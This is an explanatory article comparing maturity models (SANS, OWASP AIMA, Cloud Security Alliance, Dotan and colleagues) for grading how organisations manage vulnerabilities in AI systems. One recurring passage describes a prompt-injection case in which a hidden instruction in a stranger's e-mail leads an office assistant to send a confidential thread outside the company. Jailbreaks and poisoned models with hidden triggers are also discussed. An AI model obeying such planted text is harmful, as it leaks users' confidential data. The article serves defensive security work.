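# Maturity models for how organisations manage vulnerabilities in AI systems

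## What is graded, and what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

A maturity model is a set of ordered levels that describe how developed an organisation's practices are in some area. An organisation compares its practices with each level, on its own or with an outside assessor, to get a grade and some idea of what to improve next. Such models exist for software development, risk management, privacy and cybersecurity, and several for the security of AI systems appeared in 2025 and 2026. These grade, among other things, how well an organisation finds, records, ranks and fixes flaws in the AI it builds or uses. This is hard to define because people disagree about which flaws count as vulnerabilities.

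### The five levels

Many of these ladders follow the Capability Maturity Model, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began to develop in November 1986, in answer to a request for a method by which the US government could judge its software contractors. The idea of five steps is older. Philip Crosby had published a five-stage grid for quality management in 1979, and engineers at IBM had adapted it to software. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, define the levels roughly as follows:

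1. Initial: work is ad hoc, and success depends on individuals.
2. Repeatable: projects track cost, schedule and functionality, with enough discipline to repeat an earlier success on a similar project.
3. Defined: the organisation has a documented standard process, and every project uses an approved version of it.
4. Managed: the organisation measures its process and its products in detail and controls both by those measurements.
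5. Optimizing: measurements and trials of new ideas feed back into the process all the time.

Maturity levels form an ordinal scale, so they give an order but not the distances between levels. Paulk and colleagues estimate that moving from Level 1 to Level 2 can take several years, and each later step about two years. A level also describes how an organisation works, and only indirectly what it produces. Paulk and colleagues distinguish process capability, the range of results one can expect from a process, from process performance, the results a project actually achieves. They acknowledge that Level 1 organisations often produce software that works, but these organisations have no good reason to expect the same result next time.

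*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) reports two common criticisms of maturity models, that they oversimplify and that too little empirical work supports them. It adds that maturity models for AI ethics tend to assume a single path of improvement, often from written policy to practice. A small firm may have the practice before anyone writes the policy, and one start-up told the researchers it feared a poor grade because it lacked paperwork. The same concern applies to security, where assessors want evidence (a document, log, record or test result they can inspect) and informal practices produce little of it.

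### Vulnerability management in conventional IT

In ordinary computing, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit, and vulnerability management is the ongoing work of dealing with these weaknesses. An organisation learns of a flaw from a scanner, manual testing or an outside report. It records the flaw, the affected system, the system's owner and the date. A flaw in a public product often also gets a CVE ID, an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Program, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The organisation then ranks the flaw against the others by its severity, whether attackers already have a working exploit, and how much the affected system matters.

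The next step is remediation or mitigation. Remediation removes the cause of the flaw, typically with a patch. Mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. Finally, someone verifies that the fix worked, and by then new flaws have arrived. As Jonathan Risto writes for SANS, a security training institute, "You cannot win at vulnerability management"; an organisation can only get better at it.

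Risto and a colleague, David Hazar, turned this routine into a ladder, the SANS Vulnerability Management Maturity Model. The grid on SANS's *Key Metrics* poster has twelve rows under five headings (Prepare, Identify, Analyze, Communicate and Treat), and each row has its own description of each of five levels. Four of the twelve, shortened and turned on their side, look like this:

| Level | Automated scanning | Reports from outsiders | Ranking | Patching |
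|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Initial | Irregular | Case by case | The severity score that comes with the finding | By hand, or whenever administrators and users schedule it |
| 2 Managed | A set schedule in some departments | A basic disclosure policy and a contact address | Adds whether an exploit exists | A standard schedule and some automation, in places |
| 3 Defined | Minimum requirements for the whole organisation | A fuller policy with rules of engagement, tracking and feedback | Adds the importance of the affected system | Deadlines for every department |
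| 4 Quantitatively Managed | Measurement of coverage, false alarms and missed flaws | Measurement of compliance with the policy | Adds general threat intelligence | Measurement of success rates and missed deadlines |
| 5 Optimizing | Automatic, as part of building and releasing software | Testing campaigns with specific goals | Adds intelligence about threats to this company | Deadlines that change in the light of patching data and incidents |

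(The names are a small trap. "Managed" was Level 4 in 1993 and is Level 2 in the SANS grid.)

RH-ISAC's *Using the SANS Vulnerability Management Maturity Model in Your Vulnerability Management Process*, a guide from the retail and hospitality industries' body for sharing threat information, explains that an organisation grades itself area by area rather than getting one level for its whole programme. A company can be at Level 4 in scanning and Level 1 in handling reports from outsiders. In Risto's account of the model's policy row, organisations usually reach Level 2 when an auditor notices a missing policy and somebody writes one in a hurry.

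SANS (2023) also offers a spreadsheet that calculates the grades from answers to yes-or-no questions. This is convenient, but people may mistake the questions for the model. Paulk and colleagues complain that this happened too often with the questionnaire that the Software Engineering Institute released with its first framework in 1987.

The SANS grid has no separate row for verification. The closest items are the success rate of patches and, among the poster's suggested metrics, the rate at which closed vulnerabilities reopen. Risto's *Introducing the CTEM Maturity Model* proposes a later maturity model, for continuous threat exposure management, that includes a phase for testing whether controls and fixes work.

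All of this assumes that a flaw is discrete, that a scanner can find it, and that a supplier will eventually patch it. With a trained model, a scanner may be unable to find the flaw, and the supplier may never patch it.

### Where the flaw lies

An AI vulnerability is a flaw in an AI system's model, data or surrounding software that someone can exploit to cause harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of an expert workshop convened by Georgetown and Stanford, uses "model" only for the parameters that training produces. The system also includes everything around the model, such as sensors, preprocessing code, logical rules and hardware. The report defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)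 Operational Rules* (2026) use nearly the same words. They also describe a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that damages confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) or availability (keeping the system working).

The flaw can be in the surrounding software, which loads the model, serves it and connects it to other programs. For example, some file formats for storing models let an attacker hide code that runs when somebody loads the file. These are ordinary software flaws, and the usual vulnerability management cycle works for them.

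A vulnerability in an AI system can lie in its data or supply chain, such as poisoned training examples, tampered model files or a compromised repository. A poisoned image classifier may work normally until a hidden trigger appears in a picture. Under the CVE Program's rules, a product that someone has modified to make it malicious may count as a vulnerability, so whether a poisoned model counts is open to judgement.

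A vulnerability can also lie in a model's learned behaviour. Even when the code has no bug and nobody has tampered with the data, certain inputs can make the model misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign or output a private record from its training set.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* divides the field in much the same way, as does Maugeri's *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025), which sorts CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, AI supply chain flaws and adversarial flaws. According to the CVE Board's October minutes (2025), a working group drafting guidance on AI products stressed that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

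Many real cases straddle the boundaries, though. Suppose a company, the deployer, gives its staff an office assistant that runs on a model trained by a separate developer. The company has connected the assistant to staff mailboxes, so it can read incoming e-mail and send e-mail in an employee's name. A stranger e-mails an employee and hides a passage meant for the assistant in the message. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's e-mail, the message enters the model's input together with the company's own instructions. The model treats the hidden passage as another instruction and follows it, and the assistant sends a confidential thread to an outside address, even though the stranger never had a password and the employee did nothing unusual.

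Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows, as an instruction, text that it was supposed to read as data. David C explains why it works in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. Developers may mark one part as instructions and another as content, but the model has no firm internal boundary between the two.

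The office assistant has a flaw in learned behaviour. It also has one in the surrounding software, because the company gave a program that reads strangers' mail the power to send mail. David C passes on two developers' rule of thumb that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The company could apply that rule next week, but it cannot retrain the model, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the model's weakness. Sorting flaws by where they lie is useful mainly because it shows who can act on them.

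### Four hard cases

Even an expert may struggle to tell an attack from ordinary use. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person wearing sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera. The system fails in the same way whether or not the person means to fool it. Other cases depend on what counts as "harm" or on whose policy somebody has broken.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user has certainly broken one of the developer's policies, but it is less clear that it is a security policy, since in the simplest case nobody gains access to anything and no service goes down. The CVE Program tells its members not to count behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability. They also shouldn't count the mere ability to get round a defence that is imperfect by nature, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or badly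 implemented. Refusal training looks like such a defence, although the rule refers to detection and exploit mitigation and may not extend to it. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) classifies jailbreaks as "AI model safety vulnerabilities" but excludes them from its scope. Under the wider definition, which requires only that someone can exploit the flaw to cause harm, a jailbreak that yields dangerous help is a vulnerability, though one that yields a rude poem probably isn't.

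A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces without an attacker prompting it. It can do great damage without being a vulnerability, because nobody has exploited anything. It becomes a vulnerability when an outsider can predict it and exploit it. For example, an attacker might foresee which non-existent software package a coding assistant will recommend and publish malicious code under that name.

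Papers disagree on whether biased output counts as a vulnerability. Musser and colleagues list bias separately from vulnerabilities, as another "negative property" that a system may have. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, want a vulnerability database for AI to include biases in training data. The definition given above fits the narrower view. A lending model that marks down applicants from one district does harm, perhaps unlawfully, but this is not a vulnerability under that definition because no adversary is involved. It would be a vulnerability if an applicant could reliably sway the model with a certain phrase. The drawback of the narrower view is that bias reports go to another department, so a grade for vulnerability management will not reflect how they are handled.

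Another case is an agent, an AI system that acts through other software, with more permissions than its job needs. The CVE rules help decide whether this is a vulnerability because they cover insecure settings. Under these rules, default settings that cause surprising or undocumented security behaviour should count as a vulnerability in the product, but well-documented changes that an authorised user makes should not. If the office assistant arrived from its supplier able to write to any address, and the manual didn't mention this, the product has a vulnerability. If the company's own administrator switched that on, the product has none, but the company's system is just as exposed. A company that manages its own vulnerabilities therefore needs to record flaws that no public catalogue will list. Cochran (2026), in *AI Security Maturity Model eBook*, describes a Principle of Least Agency, under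 which the company asks whether the agent needs to act by itself at all before deciding what it may access.

### A new kind of flaw, or an old one by a new route

People arguing about AI vulnerabilities often compare them with SQL injection, a web attack about thirty years old. The attacker types database commands into a form, and the website passes them to the database, which runs them.

NVIDIA takes the comparison to show that models are seldom at fault. In a SQL injection attack, the database works as designed, and the fault is in the website that exposed it. Likewise, a model that an attacker probes or tricks is performing inference as designed, and the fault is in the application that gave the attacker unsupervised access. NVIDIA would ask anyone proposing a CVE ID for a model whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether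 the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help people find and fix it. It answers no to both in nearly every case, with deliberately poisoned models as the possible exception. HackerOne's *The AI Security Playbook* is blunter, calling prompt injection the new SQL injection and excessive agency the new privilege escalation. HackerOne sells security testing, so it has an interest in claiming that existing skills carry over.

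Current practice gives this side some support. CIRCL's copy of the standard catalogue of weakness types, *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), has an entry that covers prompt injection. CIRCL also lists a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, under that entry and gives the range of affected versions, as it would for any other bug.

Fazelnia and colleagues disagree, arguing that the existing catalogues suit static flaws in code, whereas AI flaws often stem from training data, model architecture or the learning algorithm. They propose a separate database with its own identifiers and list of weaknesses. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, from Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, likewise says that the CVE system does not cover poisoning and evasion attacks. The two sides treat membership inference, in which an outsider works out whether a given person's record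 was in the training data, very differently. Fazelnia and colleagues use it as their sample database entry and rate it 9.0 out of 10, while NVIDIA considers it expected model behaviour.

David C rejects the comparison with SQL injection for a different reason. Databases treat instructions and data differently, so programmers could enforce the separation with parameterised queries, which fixed the problem at its root. Language models have no such separation to enforce. The comparison is therefore accurate about where the vulnerability is, but not about how to fix it. A new release of GitLab ended the list of affected versions, but no GitLab release could make language models in general separate instructions from data.

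Musser and colleagues come down somewhere in between. They list four differences from ordinary software flaws:

- AI flaws arise from an interaction of data and training algorithm that is hard to predict.
- A patch may mean retraining, at great expense and with some loss of performance, or may be impossible.
- A flaw may come and go as the model changes, or exist in one locally adapted copy and not in the next.
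- It is often uncertain what counts as a flaw in the first place.

They nonetheless decline to call AI vulnerabilities different in kind, and they think existing frameworks general enough to take them in, with adjustments.

When an AI office assistant leaks a thread, the breach is one of confidentiality, which is a familiar security problem. Deciding what to do next is harder. The dispute over what belongs in the CVE catalogue matters less for grading, provided companies don't mistake the rules of a public catalogue for their own. NVIDIA has a fair case that a CVE entry saying a model is susceptible to trickery helps no one. But a deployer that recorded only flaws with CVE IDs would have no record of the weakness most likely to hurt it.

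### Two confusions of terms

A vulnerability is a condition, and an incident is an event. The office assistant is vulnerable from the day the company connects it to the mailboxes, even if no stranger ever exploits that connection to cause an incident. Incidents can also happen without a vulnerability, as when an employee relies on a hallucinated figure. The literature uses the two terms loosely. Fazelnia and colleagues propose a vulnerability database but call it an "AI incident database" in their abstract. Cochran does distinguish between two sorts of incident, assigning prompt injection and theft of data or models to the security team, and harmful bias and hallucination to the legal or risk department.

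The other, newer confusion is between flaws in AI systems and flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Much of the talk about AI and vulnerabilities in 2026 concerns the second kind. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) is about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and the thousands of holes it found in operating systems and browsers. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum in July, for which more than 700 people registered, on discovery by AI and the load it puts on those who must check and fix the findings. The same overworked people deal with both kinds, but flaws in AI systems, such as the one that lets the office assistant leak its mail, exist whether or not AI is used to find bugs.

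### No ladder for this alone

No published maturity model appears to grade only the management of AI vulnerabilities. Several come close but are broader. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model* covers a whole security programme, with twelve categories and five levels, and its *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* says the model does not measure any single AI project. Cochran's model for SANS is similarly broad. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), a survey with a maturity model for responsible AI, mentions vulnerability management only in the description of one level of one component, cybersecurity. Dotan and colleagues' questionnaire has sixty statements about AI risk, only one of which is about whether the organisation regularly evaluates and documents security issues. HackerOne's *AI Security Testing Is the Maturity Milestone for Modern Organizations*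 instead grades how far a company has gone in deploying AI, with a simple marketing chatbot at Level 1.

Anyone who wants to judge how well an organisation manages vulnerabilities in AI systems has to combine AI security models, scales for handling ordinary vulnerabilities, and AI governance models. The company with the office assistant could use an AI security model to judge whether it controls what its agents may do. A scale like the SANS grid would show how well it handles an outsider's report of the hidden-message trick. It would need a governance model to learn whether anyone had weighed the risk of letting a program that reads strangers' mail also send mail.

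## How the AI security maturity models define and score a level

An AI security maturity model turns answers about an organisation's practices into a number. The main models do this so differently that their numbers are not interchangeable. In the model from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, Level 1 for a practice means a company has done everything on the first list for that practice. In the Cloud Security Alliance's model, Level 1 means a company has no AI-specific security capabilities.

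Two models from June 2026 have similar names but measure something else. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026), an overview by a security vendor, describes an AI Adoption Maturity Model from Accenture and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Only one of its eight dimensions covers risk and governance, so a company could score well mostly for how it has adopted AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) covers the launch of the other, a second OWASP model for companies that deploy AI agents faster than they can govern them.

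### Dotan and colleagues: three ratings and a reason

Dotan and colleagues built their model in 2024 to cover AI ethics, including security. They started from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide that divides AI risk management into four functions: Map, Measure, Manage and Govern. They rewrote its recommendations as short statements about what "we" do, to stress that people are responsible. They report 60 statements in nine topics, but their appendix lists 59.

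An evaluator can score every statement or only the nine topics. The evaluator skips statements about stages of development that a system hasn't reached. A company with several AI systems can score each one separately and combine the results, or score the whole organisation at once.

For each statement or topic, the evaluator rates the company low, medium or high on three metrics:

- Coverage is how many of NIST's recommended activities the company carries out.
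- Robustness is how well it carries them out. The work should be regular, systematic and adaptable, with trained staff, enough resources and the involvement of other departments.
- Input diversity is how wide a range of people, inside and outside the company, contribute to the work.

A low rating counts as one point, a medium as two and a high as three. The total gives a score from 1 to 5:

| Points | Score | Ratings that lead to it |
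|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Three lows |
| 4–5 | 2 | One medium and two lows; two mediums and a low; one high and two lows |
| 6–7 | 3 | Three mediums; one of each; one high and two mediums; two highs and a low |
| 8 | 4 | Two highs and a medium |
| 9 | 5 | Three highs |

Of the 27 possible combinations of the three ratings, 13 produce a 3, the middle of the scale, and a single low rating rules out anything higher. A security team that tests every AI system thoroughly and on schedule could still get a 3 because it took advice from hardly anyone. Counting input diversity this heavily makes sense for fairness, where the people a system affects may know things its engineers don't. It is less obvious that it should be a third of the grade for handling prompt injection, although a company that welcomes reports from outside researchers would presumably get credit for doing so.

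Evaluators also have to give their evidence and reasoning, and to distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence that the company doesn't do something. Dotan and colleagues demonstrate this on two public documents. OpenAI's 1,200-word statement of its approach to safety, from April 2023, covers only two of the NIST framework's areas of risk, performance and privacy. They rate it low for coverage and robustness, so it could score no higher than 2 whatever its third rating. Duolingo's 18-page standard for its English test covers nearly all the areas, and they rate it high for coverage. Dotan and colleagues use each document as the only evidence, so the grades describe what the two companies wrote there and may be a poor guide to what they did.

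The evaluator can then average the scores by NIST function or by subject, such as fairness, privacy or security. A high average for Govern with low averages for the other functions suggests that a company has policies but does not carry them out. Someone interested in vulnerabilities would look at the average for security. Two statements name security directly, one about evaluating and documenting security issues and the other about keeping the system's security up to the company's standards. A company that scores 5 on the first and 1 on the second finds its flaws but does not fix them, yet it averages 3, the same as a company that scores 3 on both.

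Dotan and colleagues expect evaluators to apply the ratings very differently, and they doubt that organisations will always know how to interpret a combined score. They consider some subjectivity useful because the purpose is to convey a judgement and the reasons for it. The model is therefore better suited to discussion within one company than to comparing companies.

### OWASP: every question up to the level

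The later models are closer to security work. OWASP released its AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA) in August 2025. *AI Inside*, a set of slides by the project's lead (Meucci, 2025), lists eight areas: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. AIMA adapts an older OWASP model for ordinary software, the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), and like SAMM has three levels.

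Each area contains several practices. Implementation, for example, includes secure build, secure deployment and defect management. SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI*, an unofficial summary, explains that AIMA divides the criteria into two streams. "Create & Promote" covers setting up the work, and "Measure & Improve" covers checking how well it goes.

According to the same summary, the assessor works through a sheet of yes-or-no questions for each practice. A company reaches a level only if it can answer yes to every question up to and including that level. If it also meets some of the criteria for the next level, it gets a plus, as in "Level 1+". A company with no appreciable activity is at Level 0.

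Meucci describes the answers differently. They have four possible values: 0 for no maturity, 0.33 for initial, 0.66 for partial and 1 for full. This can change which of two companies comes out ahead, as an example from defect management shows. OWASP SAMM's *Defect Management* sets out the practice that AIMA took over:

| Level | Defect tracking | Metrics and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record security defects in every project | Review the records regularly for quick improvements |
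| 2 | Rate all defects in the same way across the organisation, and set a deadline for each class of severity | Collect standard metrics and use them to choose central initiatives |
| 3 | Enforce the deadlines, and connect the defect system to other tools | Keep improving the metrics and compare them with other sources |

Suppose there is one tracking question per level. Company A records defects in every project, has a common severity scale that only some teams use, and enforces no deadlines. Its answers are worth 1, 0.66 and 0. Company B does all three, but only in its larger projects, so it gets 0.66 three times. Adding the values puts B ahead, 1.98 to 1.66. Under the strict rule, A is at Level 1 and B is at Level 0, because some of B's projects don't record defects.

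Both results are defensible. B probably fixes more flaws, but an attacker may prefer to target its smaller projects, where nobody has a list of the flaws. Anyone comparing two AIMA grades needs to know which rule the assessors used.

Graded answers can become outdated as an organisation adds applications. In OWASP SAMM, for example, an organisation can answer that it enforces its deadlines for none, some, at least half, or most or all of its applications. A company that doubles its number of applications can drop from "most" to "some" even if nobody does less work. If it doesn't redo the assessment, it keeps the higher grade. OWASP SAMM's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026) calls this "maturity inflation" and predicts it where AI coding tools greatly increase how much software a company writes.

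That post also acknowledges that SAMM never mentions AI. The SAMM team still considers it a good basic structure for a security programme, but thinks flaws such as prompt injection need dedicated controls from elsewhere. AIMA fills part of this gap with its areas for data, privacy and responsible AI. However, it keeps SAMM's idea of a defect as something a project can record, rate and fix by a deadline. This idea suits a bug in the code around a model better than a weakness in what the model has learned.

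An AIMA assessment can be light or detailed. The light version requires only interviews and a review of some documents. In the detailed version, according to SecurityCareers.help, assessors also check that the activities take place and collect evidence such as training records and evaluation reports. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* warns that tools for testing bias and defending against attacks on models are still limited, so assessments may stay theoretical. Meucci's slides rank a supplier with an AIMA "certificate of achievement" above one that offers only an internal report. Customers should still ask whether a certificate came from a light or detailed assessment, since the slides also invite organisations to assess themselves.

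### The Cloud Security Alliance: signs of a level

The Cloud Security Alliance didn't try to put everything a company should do into its questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026), released in May, has twelve categories in three domains:

- The Foundational Domain has governance, organisation management, identity and access management, and security monitoring.
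- The Structural Domain has infrastructure, models, applications and data.
- The Procedural Domain has risk and provider assessment; AI-supported development and the supply chain; privacy, compliance and audit; and incident response.

The five levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. A control objective is a stated outcome, such as a complete list of approved models, that assessors take as a sign that an organisation has reached a level. Level 1 has no control objectives because there is nothing yet to measure. Each of the twelve categories has one to three objectives at every level from 2 to 5, so there are between 48 and 144 in total.

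The Alliance chose objectives that distinguish one level from the next. One of its Level 2 examples is a company that reconciles three sources of information by hand. Nobody would recommend this as a permanent arrangement, and the Alliance leaves it out of the AI Controls Matrix, its catalogue of recommended controls. The practice still helps identify a company's level, because it shows that the company has a repeatable routine, which puts it above Level 1, but not yet the defined process of Level 3.

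Each objective comes with a sentence explaining why a company that meets it probably has the broader maturity of that level. A companion document describes each objective and lists the evidence an assessor should look at, such as logs, configurations or training records. Meeting an objective shows only that the company is "likely at or near" the level. The Alliance calls its levels qualitative and expects different parts of a programme to be at different levels.

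One weakness is that a company can meet a level's objectives without having the broader maturity they are meant to indicate. This may happen if a company wants Level 3 for a customer's questionnaire and works only on the Level 3 objectives. The objectives are also based on the judgement of the experts who drafted and revised them, rather than on data about which companies meet which objectives. The Cloud Security Alliance received more than 600 public comments on the model's structure, but on 20 May 2026 its chief analyst, Rich Mogull, wrote that the objectives had not yet been through public review. That review was to be the next phase, and Mogull expected readers to find some objectives too aggressive or too lax, and others missing.

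A useful addition is a label showing which kinds of deployment an objective applies to. A company may run a model on its own infrastructure, use one through a cloud provider's managed service, or get one directly from a developer or as part of another product. If the company with the office assistant bought it as a finished product, it can use the labels to leave out objectives that apply only to companies running their own models. Otherwise its grade would depend on work that only its supplier can do.

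### SANS: a weighted average under a cap

*SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* (Cochran, 2026) describes a model that produces a single overall grade. The model has three pillars: Protect (securing AI systems), Utilize (using AI for security work) and Govern (policy and oversight). Its five stages, from lowest to highest, are Unaware/Ad Hoc, Reactive/Policy-Emerging, Defined/Risk-Informed, Managed/Integrated and Optimizing/Adaptive. Cochran tried the model in field assessments with practitioners, and a panel that included people from Microsoft and the Cloud Security Alliance reviewed it.

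Assessors score every question from 0 to 5 according to the evidence. The online version, SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), has fifteen questions, five for each pillar, and takes about ten minutes. One of them is about how rigorously the company attacks its own AI systems to test them:

| Score | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | No AI-specific testing |
| 2 | Includes AI systems in its ordinary penetration tests, without testing them deeply |
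| 3 | Imitates basic attacks, and maps its defences to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI |
| 4 | Has a dedicated AI red team, and runs automated attacks whenever developers build and release software |
| 5 | Tests continuously, with automatic detection of new techniques |

A capability that the company can't document gets at most a 2. The start-up in Dotan and colleagues' study that worried about paperwork would lose points under this rule, since good testing with no written results scores no better than a superficial penetration test. Cochran's summary describes the limit as automatic, but people using the online tool choose their own scores and have to apply the limit themselves.

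The overall score is then a weighted average of the pillar scores. By default, Protect and Govern count for 35% each and Utilize for 30%. Other profiles raise the weight of Govern, to 40% for government and defence and 45% for education and research. Two rules cap the overall stage. The Governance Floor Rule limits it to one stage above the Govern pillar, and the Minimum Pillar Rule limits it to one stage above the lowest pillar.

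Take a company that scores 5 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 1 for Govern. Its average is 0.35 × 5 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.35 × 1, or 3.6. Because Govern is at 1, the company ends up at Stage 2. The table compares this with three other companies:

| Protect | Utilize | Govern | Weighted average | Limit from Govern | Limit from lowest pillar | Overall stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
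| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.6 | No effect | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.8 | No effect | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | No effect | No effect | 4 |

The company in the second row governs its AI well but hardly protects it. The governance rule would allow this company to reach the top level, so only the lowest-pillar rule lowers it to 2.

As SANS states the two rules, the governance rule never changes a result. It limits the overall stage to one above the Govern score, while the lowest-pillar rule limits it to one above the lowest of the three pillar scores. Govern is one of those pillars, so the lowest score can't be higher than the Govern score, and any company that satisfies the lowest-pillar rule also satisfies the governance rule. The only possible exception is in rounding, because SANS words one rule in terms of the pillar's "stage" and the other in terms of its "score".

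The governance rule may still be worth stating because managers can use it to see why their stage is low and what to work on first. But if SANS wants governance to hold a company back more than the other pillars do, it needs a stricter limit, such as capping the overall stage at the Govern stage. The industry profiles don't achieve this either. With 45% of the weight on Govern, the company in the first row would average 3.2 instead of 3.6 but would still be at Stage 2.

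The company in the third row protects and governs its AI as well as the scale allows, but it gets Stage 2 because its security team makes almost no use of AI for its own work. That is an odd result for someone concerned with vulnerabilities in AI systems. SANS argues that a severe weakness in any pillar is a vulnerability, however strong the others are. This is plausible for Protect and Govern, but much less so for Utilize, where a 1 may only mean that analysts sort alerts by hand. The Cloud Security Alliance deliberately left a security team's own use of AI out of its model. For a reader who wants to know about flaws in the company's AI, the SANS Protect score is more informative than the overall stage.

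### What an average hides

The caps limit how far one pillar can make up for another, but not how far one answer can make up for another within a pillar. Suppose a pillar's score is the mean of its five answers, and a company gets 5 for its inventory of AI systems, 5 for checking where its models come from, 5 for controlling what its agents may access, 4 for secure development and 1 for adversarial testing. Its Protect score is 4. If it also scores 4 for Utilize and Govern, it is at Stage 4, Managed/Integrated, and neither cap applies. Yet it does no AI-specific testing, such as sending the office assistant an e-mail with a hidden instruction.

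Some fixed requirements in Cochran's model could catch similar gaps. A company must classify its data to get past Stage 1, and from Stage 3 on, every deployed AI agent must have a documented human owner. The online tool's breakdown lists only the weighted average, the stage before caps and the cap rules. A company with a good average but no documented owners for its agents might therefore get a higher stage from the tool than the full model allows.

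Averaging across systems can also hide a weak one. A company with twenty AI applications can truthfully answer that it enforces deadlines for most of them, even if the exception is the one that reads email from strangers. An average gives all twenty equal weight, although an attacker can choose the weakest. Dotan and colleagues' option of scoring each system separately helps only if the company keeps the separate scores. Similarly, the twelve levels in the Alliance's model and the practice scores in AIMA show more than a single number does, but averaging them loses that detail.

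### Where each model puts vulnerability work

The table shows where to find the parts of each maturity model that relate to vulnerabilities. Guardrails are filters or other controls that check an AI model's inputs and outputs. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, libraries and services that make up an AI system.

| Step | OWASP's AIMA | Cloud Security Alliance | SANS | Dotan and colleagues |
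|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Verification (security testing, architecture assessment); Design (threat assessment) | Infrastructure (scanning and managing flaws in host machines); Development (library scanning); Data (detecting poisoning); Monitoring (detecting attacks) | Protect (adversarial testing, checks on models and suppliers) | Topic 4 (evaluating security issues) |
| Recording | Implementation (defect management) | Registries of models and deployments; bills of materials under Development | Govern (risk register); Protect (inventory) | Topic 4 (documenting security issues); Topic 6 (documenting the risks that remain) |
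| Ranking | Implementation (defect management) | Risk and provider assessment | Govern (risk assessment and quantification) | Topic 6 (setting priorities among responses) |
| Fixing | Implementation (defect management); Operations (incident management) | Infrastructure (host machines); Applications (guardrails, limits on tools); Incident Response (playbooks) | No separate question; guardrails under Protect, incident response under Govern | Topic 7 (keeping security up to standard); Topic 9 (monitoring and resolving issues) |

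AIMA comes closest to covering vulnerability management in a single practice. If its defect management practice follows SAMM's, one person can be responsible for recording a flaw, rating it and making sure somebody fixes it on time.

The Alliance's model spreads the work over many categories, mainly infrastructure, development, monitoring and incident response. To address the office assistant's weakness to hidden instructions, the applications team would limit what the assistant can do, the identity team would narrow its permissions, and the monitoring team would watch for attacks. Incident response would have a playbook for prompt injection. These measures are useful, but it is unclear from the category descriptions who would record the flaw, with an owner and a date. The registries and bills of materials list what the company has, so a list of models can be complete without including any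 known flaws.

The Alliance chose this arrangement because it matched the categories to the teams that companies already have, and because it assumes that a company has an ordinary security programme, which would normally include somewhere to track vulnerabilities. An organisation with such a tracker may lose nothing. An assessor should still check that the tracker accepts entries such as "the assistant obeys text in incoming mail", which has no CVE ID and no patch.

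SANS has the clearest scale for finding flaws but almost nothing on what happens to them afterwards. A company can get a 5 for adversarial testing without showing that it fixed anything the tests found. The incident response question includes how long the company takes to detect and respond to AI incidents, but that time is counted from the start of an incident, and a flaw that the red team found in March may not cause one until October. A risk register could cover the gap if the company records individual flaws in it, but many registers have broader entries, such as "misuse of AI agents", which stay open for years even as the company fixes individual flaws.

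The steps in Dotan and colleagues' questionnaire follow one another more naturally. A company measures its risks, prioritises its responses, acts, and records the risks it leaves unmitigated. That record is valuable for AI, where some weaknesses will remain. But the questionnaire's statements are about risk in general, and a company could satisfy most of them with one yearly review and no routine for handling individual vulnerabilities.

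### One path or several

Besides the order of policy and practice, Dotan and colleagues also object to a single path of improvement because companies differ in size and in how they are run. Microsoft's model for responsible AI, for example, puts the support of senior management at the last stage, which is reasonable for a company of its size. In a small firm, the founder usually starts the effort, so support from the top comes first. Other models begin with local efforts that the company later extends to the whole organisation, which may suit a loosely run firm better than a large corporation.

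Their own model has no prescribed order. A large corporation might start with high scores for Govern and improve its Measure and Manage scores later, while a small one might do the reverse, and both companies' average scores would rise.

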